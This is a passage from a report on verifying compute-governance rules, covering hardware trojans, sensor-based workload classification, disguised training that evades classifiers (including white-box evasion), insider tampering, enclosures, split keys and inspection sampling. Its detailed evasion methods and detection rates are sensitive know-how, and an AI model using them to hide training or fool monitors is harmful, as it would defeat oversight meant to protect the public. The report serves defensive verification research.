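In *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) put one of these sensors beside an open-source NVIDIA accelerator on a programmable chip. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal runs from three kinds of attack on the AI model, such as inputs designed to fool it. The classifier was right 94.0 per cent of the time if two similar kinds of attack counted as one, and it misjudged 2.6 per cent of normal runs. When they moved the sensor elsewhere on the chip, accuracy fell to between 41 and 48 per cent. Adding recordings from the new positions to the training data raised accuracy to between 70 and 91 per cent.

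In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026), Vincent Meyers tested voltage sensors on hardware faults, which are closer to what a trojan does. He flipped random bits in the parameters of three small networks on programmable chips. His detector combined evidence from successive runs and found most levels of damage more than 99 per cent of the time without false alarms. On the largest network, it needed 11 runs when 5 per cent of the parameters were wrong and several hundred when 2 per cent were. At 1 per cent, it could not find the fault in an acceptable time. The trojan in *Evil from Within* changed only 0.069 per cent of its model's parameters.

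Neither experiment included a hardware trojan, and both detectors were trained on examples of the problems they were meant to detect. A verifier would not have recordings of an unknown trojan in operation, so they would have to rely on departures from the chip's normal behavior.

Voltage sensors can also reveal far more than a regulator needs. Meyers reconstructed private images and sound recordings from their readings, which undermines the claim that telemetry exposes little about a customer's work. In *The Risk of Outsourcing*, Moos and Moradi (2020) warn that a sensor could itself be the trojan, hidden in a circuit block bought from a supplier and used to eavesdrop on encryption elsewhere on the chip.

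### When the buyer suspects the seller

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU the company had made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the United States for exported chips to have tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs also have no kill switches or spyware. He argued that building in such functions would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

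NVIDIA had no practical way to prove this. To be convincing, it would have had to hand over the layout, the firmware's source code and a way to check that the chips matched both. The layout of a leading GPU is among the company's most valuable secrets. Chinese laboratories could open as many H20s as they liked, but without the layout they would have to reconstruct the circuit from images and then work out which parts had no legitimate purpose. Warnecke and colleagues consider that infeasible in practice for a manufactured accelerator, although they accept that states have the resources to try. A remote shut-off could also be in the firmware, where examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal it.

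If a rule required chips to verify their location, the seller would be admitting that the chips contain a circuit that reports on the buyer, and the buyer would want to know what else the circuit can do. Signed telemetry has the same problem under a treaty between rival states. The country that designs the chips would be asking the other to trust its hardware, and would also be well placed to falsify the readings from its own data centres.

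### Open designs, random samples and simpler chips

Publishing the design would let both sides review it. This is possible for some accelerators, and the NVIDIA design that Yan and colleagues used is already public. But reviewers can't tell from the design what the factory made. Warnecke and colleagues point out that someone could swap the trusted design for an altered copy during manufacturing, and conclude that security-critical accelerators need a trusted factory.

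Imaging can check how a chip was manufactured, but it leaves the chip unusable. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) therefore recommends combining it with cut-and-choose, in which the inspector randomly chooses which chips to open and which to use. The inspector must choose after delivery, because otherwise the supplier could send clean chips to the laboratory.

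If the trojan is in the masks, opening one chip may be enough. If the supplier has altered only 1 per cent of the chips in a delivery, the inspector has to open about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of 30,000 dollars each, that would destroy 9 million dollars' worth of GPUs, which a large buyer could afford. The greater obstacle is the microscope work, which would take about 1,000 years for 300 GPUs on one microscope at the pace of the 2023 trial.

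A small monitoring chip would make the task manageable. Signing a few readings a second does not need an advanced process, so the chip could be one square millimetre and be made on a 40-nanometre process. Opening 300 of them and inspecting them with one microscope would take less than two years, with about 14 false alarms per chip to check by hand. The chip's designers could publish the layout, leave out cells that look alike and formally prove that the circuit does what it should, though dopant trojans would remain a risk.

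Such a chip would need its own current and temperature sensors, because a trojan in the GPU could otherwise feed it false readings. It would then be similar to the instruments that Cankaya, and Baker and colleagues, want to place outside the GPU. A verifier can therefore hope for strong evidence about a small monitor, but not yet about the GPU it monitors.

Better evidence could change that judgement. The four chips in the public image collection are all at least two technology generations behind current GPUs, and none contains a real trojan. A blind trial on chips made with a recent process, some with real trojans built in, would show how quickly detection gets worse as features shrink. Voltage sensors need a similar trial on a manufactured accelerator. A count of the lookalike cells in the libraries used for current GPUs would be much easier to obtain. Dorschel and colleagues say their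 comparison can work directly from a library's design data, so a foundry could do it without opening any chips.

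## Whether honest sensors can be misled by a disguised workload

Even if the monitoring chip is clean, the sensors are accurate and nobody has altered the readings, an operator can hide training by changing the work until its readings, signed or not, resemble those of permitted work. The verifier then has to rely on workload classification, which means working out from the readings what kind of work a chip is doing.

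### Recognising training from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. They made 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and read the nine NVML counters once a second.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Language models of up to 70 billion parameters, image recognition |
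| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idling |

Their software cuts each record into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each one, including the average and spread of every counter and how closely power resembles its value a few seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the trees' combined results give a probability that the window contains training. The verifier chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm.

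The forest classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. Rahman and Tajdari tested it only on runs it had not learned from, but it had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows in which no training took place. At that rate, a GPU that was not training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. If 100 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 were secretly training, checking every GPU once would flag about 99 of them, along with about 3,060 that were not training. A verifier could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more training, or could wait for repeated flags from the same GPU. Waiting would not help much if the false alarms came from a few kinds of inference that always resemble training.

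### Disguises the classifier has not seen

In each of the test's five rounds, the evader introduced new disguises and the monitor then retrained the classifier on them. The disguises involved manipulating how busy the GPU looked, reducing memory use, imitating other work, making training look like inference, spreading it over several GPUs, or exploiting knowledge of the classifier.

After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. But a real evader would look for a disguise that nobody had catalogued, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on one family of disguises at a time after training it only on ordinary work and other families.

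| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining, with the family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulated activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training passed off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
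| 5 | White-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate for a family left out of training was 92.2 per cent, or 95.2 per cent excluding the two white-box families. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90 per cent. One of these, with a rate of 59 per cent, came from the first round, so an evader can have some success without inside knowledge.

The high detection rate for multi-GPU workloads is encouraging, because large training runs need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the traffic between GPUs, which follows a different pattern in training than in inference. The nine counters do not cover NVLink, the direct connection between NVIDIA GPUs, so the classifier could have detected that traffic only through its effect on other readings. The test was also fairly easy. It had only four multi-GPU families, and they were so similar that leaving one out still left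 close matches in the training data. Even a classifier trained without any disguised workloads caught 72 to 100 per cent of the disguised multi-GPU workloads.

### Why three times the computation does not identify training

Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the physical requirements of training. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token (a word or part of a word) therefore takes about three times the computation of inference on the same token and, by their account, about three times the energy.

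The monitor measures power but not how many tokens the chip has processed. A GPU that averages 600 watts for an hour uses 2.16 million joules. Suppose, for illustration, that inference takes 0.2 joules per token and training takes 0.6. The GPU could have run inference on 10.8 million tokens or trained on 3.6 million, and the monitor would show the same total.

Energy use per operation also varies by far more than a factor of three. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the most energy-intensive operations on an A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

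In another experiment, Rahman and Tajdari compared the arithmetic intensity of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 with that of training. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of the set-ups, or 35 per cent, it fell within the range of training. They concluded that a monitor has to look at how the readings change over time.

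The threefold ratio would be useful to a verifier who could count tokens independently, for example with a network tap on the cable that carries prompts and answers. In the example above, if the tap counted only 3.6 million tokens, the GPU would have used three times as much energy as the declared inference needed.

Rahman and Tajdari's physical features include cumulative energy and the correlation between power and memory use. In a 30-second window, cumulative energy is the average power times 30, so it adds no information to the average power, which the classifier already has. The correlation measures whether power and memory use rise and fall together. Training has to keep intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, so its memory use may follow its activity differently from that of inference. But the memory counter is a bookkeeping entry that software can change without doing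 any computation. One disguise fooled an earlier classifier this way, and Rahman and Tajdari responded with features that describe how memory use levels off.

The version meant for deployment first decides whether a workload is AI and then, if it is, whether it is training. For the second decision, it ignores absolute levels of power and memory and uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings.

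There is good evidence that changes in current are enough to identify the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure total energy. A classifier using these recordings still separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

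The optimiser update is mainly what distinguishes training in these recordings. This step writes the new parameters into memory, and inference doesn't have it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the GPU's current briefly dips. An evader therefore has to hide the update, which may be easier than hiding two thirds of the computation.

### When the operator can read the detector

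In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari tested their disaster scenario, a stolen detector, by letting the evader examine the classifier from the fourth.

Under a treaty, both sides would probably get the detector as a condition of the agreement, because a state would be unlikely to accept accusations from a program it could not inspect. Neither side would then have to steal it. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to be open source for a similar reason. Between rival states, an evader would therefore normally have white-box access to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's description fits a cloud provider better, because the provider can keep its detector from its customers. Even a provider would first have to retrain the classifier on private data, since Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs publicly.

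The figures of 43 and 87 per cent are too optimistic for a treaty. They come from disguises that exploited the fourth-round classifier but were tested against a newer one. The evader had not examined the newer classifier, which had been trained on other white-box disguises. Detection fell as low as 6 per cent against the classifier that the evader had examined. If the detector is open, the operator can examine each new version before choosing a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether further white-box rounds would make the classifier robust or whether an evader with full access would always escape detection.

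The 43 per cent figure comes from three variants of one disguise, which hides low-rank adaptation (LoRA) among inference. LoRA modifies a finished model by training a small number of added parameters, so it is less of a concern for a rule about very large training runs. The newer classifier caught white-box disguises of full training 87 per cent of the time.

Kimpson and colleagues designed a facility power meter that looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. They assumed that the operator would know the detector, its alarm threshold and the meter's specifications, but not the random noise in the readings. In simulations, they tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of these, the detector still caught at least 95 per cent of training in five-minute windows.

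The strongest disguise in the study made the training schedule irregular and hid 73 per cent of the windows. Over a full day, the detector caught 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Watching for longer would not have caught all the others, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs left too little evidence for the test ever to flag them.

### Keeping the timing secret

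A verifier could publish the detector but keep the timing of its measurements secret and change it for every audit. This would work against disguises that depend on knowing when each measurement window begins, as the white-box evader's did.

With NVML, the verifier can get this benefit without a secret schedule. Reading the counters adds almost no overhead, so the verifier can record every second and choose the window boundaries at random after the work has finished, when it is too late for a leak to help anyone disguise the workload.

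Random spot checks make more sense for costly instruments, such as high-speed current probes that the verifier moves between GPUs. If hidden training takes up a tenth of a GPU's time, and the verifier checks 50 short windows at random, the chance that at least one contains training is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The detector also has to recognise the training. If it does so 43 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one correct alarm is

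1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.43)⁵⁰ = 89%

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, an honest GPU would raise at least one alarm in 79 per cent of such audits, so one alarm would be weak evidence. The verifier would have to check many more windows and compare the number of alarms with the number expected from an honest GPU.

These calculations assume that the windows are independent, which favours the verifier. A steady mixture of training and inference looks much the same at any moment, so if it fools the detector in one window, it will probably fool it in the next, and keeping the timing of the windows secret does little to help.

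In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' detector caught only 33 per cent of training when the meter took one reading a second instead of the two it needs. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection by about as much. The H100's own power readings are one-second averages, which help a verifier to expose short bursts of work but would blur the rhythm this detector relies on.

### What a disguise costs

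Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguising training would be uneconomic at the scale of frontier models, but they did not measure the cost. Gargiulo and Kulp did, for four disguises that they ran on 17 language models. In the four models for which they report costs, the disguises reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. The time a disguised run needs is

normal time ÷ (1 − share of speed lost)

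A 90-day run would therefore take 125 to 293 days, or the operator could finish on time by using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPUs.

For three of the four disguises, a classifier trained on the other disguises still detected the disguised workload at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, was harder to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip in current during the optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The rule caused no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but caused some on others. They have not tested it against an evader who knows about it.

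| Test | What the evader knew about the detector | Detection of the hardest disguise | Cost of that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The previous version | 43% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Nothing specific | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | 34–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulation) | Everything except the meter's random noise | 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computation |

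The irregular schedule in Kimpson and colleagues' study did not slow the GPUs, but it made the model learn less from the same data. They measured this penalty on a model with only 30 million parameters, and it fell to 81 per cent when they tuned the training to suit the disguise. The penalty could be higher or lower for a frontier model.

A disguise can also leave traces outside the GPU. On Rahman and Tajdari's workstation, several disguises kept the main processor so busy that the gap between wall power and GPU power more than doubled. A wall meter would show the extra power, though an honest program could cause it too.

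These costs would deter a company that trains models for profit, since doubling the computation could cancel the benefit of cheating. They are less likely to deter a government that considers a model vital to its security. Such a government might accept twice the cost, or a run that takes three times as long.

### What tests on eight GPUs leave open

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, all in one server. A frontier training run uses thousands, and the networks connecting the servers may create new patterns or new ways to hide them. All the chips were NVIDIA models released since 2020, so the results may not carry over to chips from AMD, Huawei or Google. The evaders used PyTorch, a standard framework for AI programs, but a well-funded laboratory could write its own low-level GPU code. The permitted work did not include serving many users at once, a large part of what AI data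 centres do.

The results also depend on the readings being authentic. Rahman now plans to add external sensors, because security flaws could let an evader forge the NVML counters. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research-funding site Manifund, describes a rig of six RTX 3090 gaming cards with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current coil. Tests on the rig could show whether physical signals can replace the counters, but it is no larger than the systems in the first study.

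It is also unclear how well a classifier works on software from outside the laboratory that built it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work when they tested it on a GPU model it had not seen. But Kimpson got much worse results when he tested two published classifiers, both by Gargiulo and Kulp, on his own programs and the same type of GPU. The one trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but also flagged every window of permitted prompt processing. The one trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4 per cent of the prompt processing, but missed one of the three runs completely.

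A trial on a working cluster of about 1,000 accelerators, from at least two makers, could settle much of this. Such a cluster would accumulate as many GPU-hours in seven minutes as Rahman and Tajdari's whole study did. It should serve real customers for several months while a separate team tries to hide training runs that span many servers. The verifier would have readings from the chips' own counters, current probes on some chips and a meter on the facility's power supply, and the organisers would make sure nobody could alter them.

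The evaders should get the full code of every new detector and be free to write their own GPU code. To succeed, they would have to train a model to an agreed standard, because a disguise that hides training but ruins the model is useless to them. The rounds should continue until new ones stop changing the results.

The trial should report how many hidden runs the verifier caught before they finished, how many false alarms it raised each month and how much extra computation each successful disguise needed. If the evaders could finish undetected with less than twice the normal computation, an open classifier would be useful mainly for choosing which sites to inspect. If every successful disguise took ten times the normal computation, hiding a frontier training run would be difficult even for a government. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-GPU training with an external meter,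 but they do not yet have the hardware.

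## What an insider could still do, and what limits it

Anyone allowed to run programs on a GPU can hide training among permitted work. Insiders can do more because their jobs give them more access. A technician may open the server, an engineer may hold a signing key, and an analyst may handle the evidence after it reaches the verifier. Locks and passwords do little to stop people who need the keys for their work. A second check that the same person can't access offers better protection.

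| Threat | Who could do it | Check that fails | Independent check that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over a sensor's surroundings | Technicians at the site | Signed readings, because the sensor accurately measures an altered spot | The verifier's own measurements of current and coolant heat |
| Replayed or substituted data | Administrators of the server or network | Unsigned telemetry, and signatures without a nonce | Nonces that the verifier chooses, and an outside power meter |
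| Gradual miscalibration | Maintenance and calibration staff | Residuals, if the verifier keeps refitting its model | The verifier's own meter |
| Swapped or undeclared chips | Operators and distributors | Attestation, which covers only the chips that answer | A chip registry, surprise counts and the site's total power |
| Misuse of a signing key | Staff of the chip maker or another key holder | Every signature that depends on that key | Outside meters, which do not use the key |
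| A compromised verifier | Inspectors and analysts | Any check whose result passes through that person | A second team with its own instruments and software |

An instrument outside the chip helps in every row of the table, which is the best argument for the verifier to rely on such instruments. Signed readings are still useful because they force a cheating operator to recruit technicians or key holders. Timed tasks still work if a key is stolen, but an operator with spare GPUs can defeat them. The people who install and read outside instruments are also insiders. If one technician looks after both the current meter and the flow meter, the two count as only one independent check, since that person could tamper with both.

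Gradual miscalibration is the least obvious of these threats. Suppose the 700-watt chip from the earlier example reports 2 per cent less power each month, and the verifier refits the chip's thermal resistance every month to account for ageing. Each step is at most 14 watts, far below the 60 watts that the temperature check can detect. After a year the chip reports 549 watts, the fitted resistance has risen from 0.05 to about 0.064 °C per watt, and the residual is still zero. A limit on total drift would expose this, but it would also flag untampered machines whose thermal paste has dried out. A separate current meter can distinguish the two cases, because dried paste makes a chip hotter without much changing the current it draws.

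### What chip makers promise about physical access

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the attestation of commercial secure hardware, including NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel kept to the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). However, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

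NVIDIA promises a little more for the H100. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, lists basic physical attacks among the threats the chip should resist, but excludes sophisticated ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of the same technology, also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so it provides no evidence about how well the chip would resist them.

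These limits suit the customers the makers had in mind. A company that rents a cloud server wants protection from the provider's software and from other tenants, and it relies on the provider to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) builds on this reliance by adding an organisation's endorsement to the attestation, since machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Intel likewise advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is protected. In compute governance, however, the organisation guarding the building may be under suspicion, so its endorsement gives the verifier little assurance. The verifier needs its own guard, its own seal, or a chip that resists tampering by its owner.

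### Enclosures that reveal tampering or respond to it

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it. A tamper-responding enclosure also reacts, for example by erasing the private key the chip uses to sign its readings. The flexHEG enclosure could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

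Tamper-resistant enclosures work for small devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public break of these products, though someone broke an older IBM model. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

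A GPU is much harder to enclose, because a kilowatt or more of heat has to get out. One option is to keep the chip's cooling water in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

Repairs are also a problem, because they give someone a legitimate reason to break the enclosure's seal. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about 14 interruptions a year. If one in ten required opening the enclosure, technicians would break the seal more than once a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside so that the rack can keep running after a few failures.

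Radio waves can monitor a whole server for intrusion. One antenna inside the case transmits, another receives, and any new object changes how the waves reflect. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports detecting thin probes in a running server during a ten-day experiment. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues had a robot insert a needle 0.3 millimetres thick into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system detected the needle at every position when it used a very wide band of frequencies, 7 gigahertz, but missed it at 193 positions (77.2 per cent) with 20 megahertz, which would fit more easily within radio regulations.

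The same experiment also considered an attacker who has copied the case and knows how waves normally travel inside it. To counter this, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues added a panel of 64 switchable reflectors. If the system keeps changing the panel's settings and keeps them secret, the attacker can't predict the signal the receiver expects. The settings also affected sensitivity, and at one narrow band the share of needles missed ranged from 36 to 70 per cent across 50 random settings. The researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in their own recordings, so the miss rates might be higher in a data centre with pumps, vibration and changing temperatures.

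Manufacturing variation can remove the need for a battery. No two enclosures are exactly alike, so a circuit can derive a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. According to Petrie and Aarne, deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so they suggest pairing the mesh with sensors that respond within milliseconds.

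Simpler measures may be enough for verification. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those that monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but defeating thousands of them in view of a camera would be difficult. The verifier would have to control the recordings, since the operator's security staff could otherwise delete the relevant footage.

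### Dividing the keys among several people

Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it, so that a single corrupt key holder can't approve false firmware. With k = 3 and n = 5, two corrupt parties can't push through a false update, and two parties who refuse to sign can't block a genuine one.

Suppose each of the five key holders has an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. The chance that at least three become corrupt that year is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key holder. The benefit depends on independence. If all five keep their keys in the same brand of device, one flaw could expose every key.

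A signature shows that someone approved an update, but it is much harder to show that nobody secretly approved another. Petrie and Aarne think ruling that out would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

Stealing an individual chip's private key lets someone impersonate only that chip. Nertney writes that NVIDIA burns a separate key into each H100 and destroys all copies during manufacturing. Anyone checking an attestation can also consult NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates, but revocation helps only after somebody has noticed the theft. A factory insider who secretly kept copies of a batch's keys could impersonate every chip in that batch.

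### Counting chips and investigating silence

A registry records each chip from the factory to its destruction. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares this to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material, and notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips on processes below 14 nanometres in 2023. With so few plants, a verifier could count the chips as they leave and compare the total with the number of valid certificates. This would expose a key holder who had certified chips that do not exist.

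A registry number does not prove that the right chip is in the right server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in an unfamiliar combination. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), attestation now covers systems with several GPUs and encrypted links between them. But *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, still treats physically swapped GPUs as out of scope. The surest check is still for an inspector to compare the hardware with the registry.

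Petrie and Aarne propose that every accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any accelerator that fails to send it. This takes away the easiest form of cheating, which is to unplug the monitor and blame a fault.

Treating every chip that stops reporting as proof of a violation would be unworkable, because a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 54 interruptions a day at the Llama 3 rate, though many would be brief. A fairer rule would give the operator a few days to bring the chip back online or hand it over if it is broken, and would count failure to produce the chip as a violation. The rule also has to specify which readings are allowed to be missing. On the H100, for example, NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off the performance counters that developers use to study their programs, because the counters could reveal a customer's work.

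### What inspecting 300 chips can find

The rule for sampling work records and opening chips also applies to inspecting a working fleet. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, the chance that a random 300 include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet is 1,000 chips, fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for 56 days to train its V3 model. An operator who altered 2,048 chips in that fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after about 150 inspections.

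The result depends on conditions that an insider can undermine.

| Situation in a fleet of 100,000 | Chance that 300 inspections, or four racks of 72, expose an alteration |
|---|---|
| 1% altered, and inspectors recognise every alteration | 95% |
| 1% altered, and inspectors recognise half of the alterations | 78% |
| 0.1% altered, and inspectors recognise every alteration | 26% |
| 1% altered, all in 14 racks, and inspectors choose four whole racks | 4% |
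| Any share altered, but inspectors cannot see the alteration | 0% |

The last row would apply to a trojan inserted at the foundry, which a check of seals and circuit boards cannot reveal. More of these checks would only add to the false reassurance. The row above it shows why inspectors should choose individual chips, even though examining a rack at a time is more convenient.

An operator can also undermine sampling by claiming that the altered chips in the sample have failed or been lost. If 1 per cent of chips are altered, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them, and three failures among 300 GPUs would not seem unusual. Inspectors therefore have to count a missing chip as possibly altered until they have seen it. They should also draw the sample on arrival, in front of both sides, so that a corrupt inspector cannot tell the operator in advance which chips will be checked.

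Surprise inspections matter because an operator with notice can undo the alterations. Suppose restoring one board takes an hour and ten technicians work around the clock. With a day's notice they could restore 240 of 1,000 altered boards, but the inspectors would still have a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the rest. With five days' notice they could restore them all. An alteration in software might take seconds to remove, so surprise does little against it.

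Inspectors also have to visit often enough to arrive during a training run. If visits happen at random times, once every 90 days on average, the chance of a visit during a 56-day run is 46 per cent. Random visits averaging once a month would raise it to about 85 per cent. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive. According to an assessment Ansari cites, a stricter version with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception is not yet feasible.

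### A company that counts the cost and a state that will pay

A company has a reason to cheat only if

gain > cost of evasion + chance of being caught × penalty

If evasion costs 20 million dollars, the chance of being caught is 95 per cent and the penalty is 100 million, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 115 million dollars. The verifier can raise that figure by inspecting more chips or imposing larger fines, even without a perfect enclosure. Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on software weaknesses, which properly enforced secure boot and signed firmware can largely address.

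A company's staff may also report a scheme to evade the rules. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and they expect a company evading AI rules to trust only a few people. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the scheme in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 26 per cent with 30 participants and 95 per cent with 300.

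According to Petrie and Aarne, a state could secretly use hundreds of specialists, and can select and punish them in ways a company cannot. It may also accept any financial cost. But altering chips one at a time is slow, and Ansari argues that even a capable state could not economically edit or probe thousands of them. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or production the more serious danger. Petrie and Aarne also say that a state helping to design the enclosure could build in a subtle weakness. The other side would then need instruments that the first state had no part in making.

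Replacing hardware regularly helps a little. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, so a state that finds a weakness may have to start again with the next generation if the designers fix it.

A state cares more about when it is caught than about the penalty. If it wants one particular model, it may accept being caught after the training run has finished. A state that breaks the agreement openly doesn't need to hide anything, so a broken seal reveals nothing new. Only an enclosure that disables the chip could then slow the state down, and the state could assign thousands of experts to defeating it.

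### A public test of the defences

Petrie and Aarne recommend that an outside red team test any proposed enclosure by attacking it. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A useful test would cover more than the enclosure and give the red team the lawful access that real insiders have.

The organisers could seal 300 current accelerators in a working, liquid-cooled data centre and run them for six months. The red team would include a maintenance technician, a system administrator, one of five key holders and one member of the inspection staff. The team would try to make 60 of the accelerators understate their energy use by at least 10 per cent for a month. Ordinary repairs would continue, and the inspectors would not know how many accelerators the team had altered, or which ones. One group of attackers would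 have a company's budget, and another would have specialist laboratory equipment and the enclosure's full design.

The organisers should publish the share of altered chips that inspectors recognised, the number of false tamper alarms, and the cost of altering the first chip and the sixtieth. They could withhold the attack methods until the makers had fixed the flaws. If inspectors recognised all 60 altered chips, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the true recognition rate for those methods was above 95 per cent. A verifier whose inspectors recognised every altered chip they examined would need about 300 inspections to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing an operator who had altered 1 per cent of its chips. If they recognised only a tenth, it would need about 3,000.

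Whom the defences deter depends on how much it costs to alter a chip once the team has learned the method, say by the sixtieth chip. If each chip still cost 50,000 dollars to alter, altering 2,048 accelerators would cost about 100 million dollars, which might stop a company but not a determined state. If the cost fell to 1,000 dollars a chip, the same operation would cost about 2 million dollars, and the enclosure would deter almost nobody who could afford the chips.
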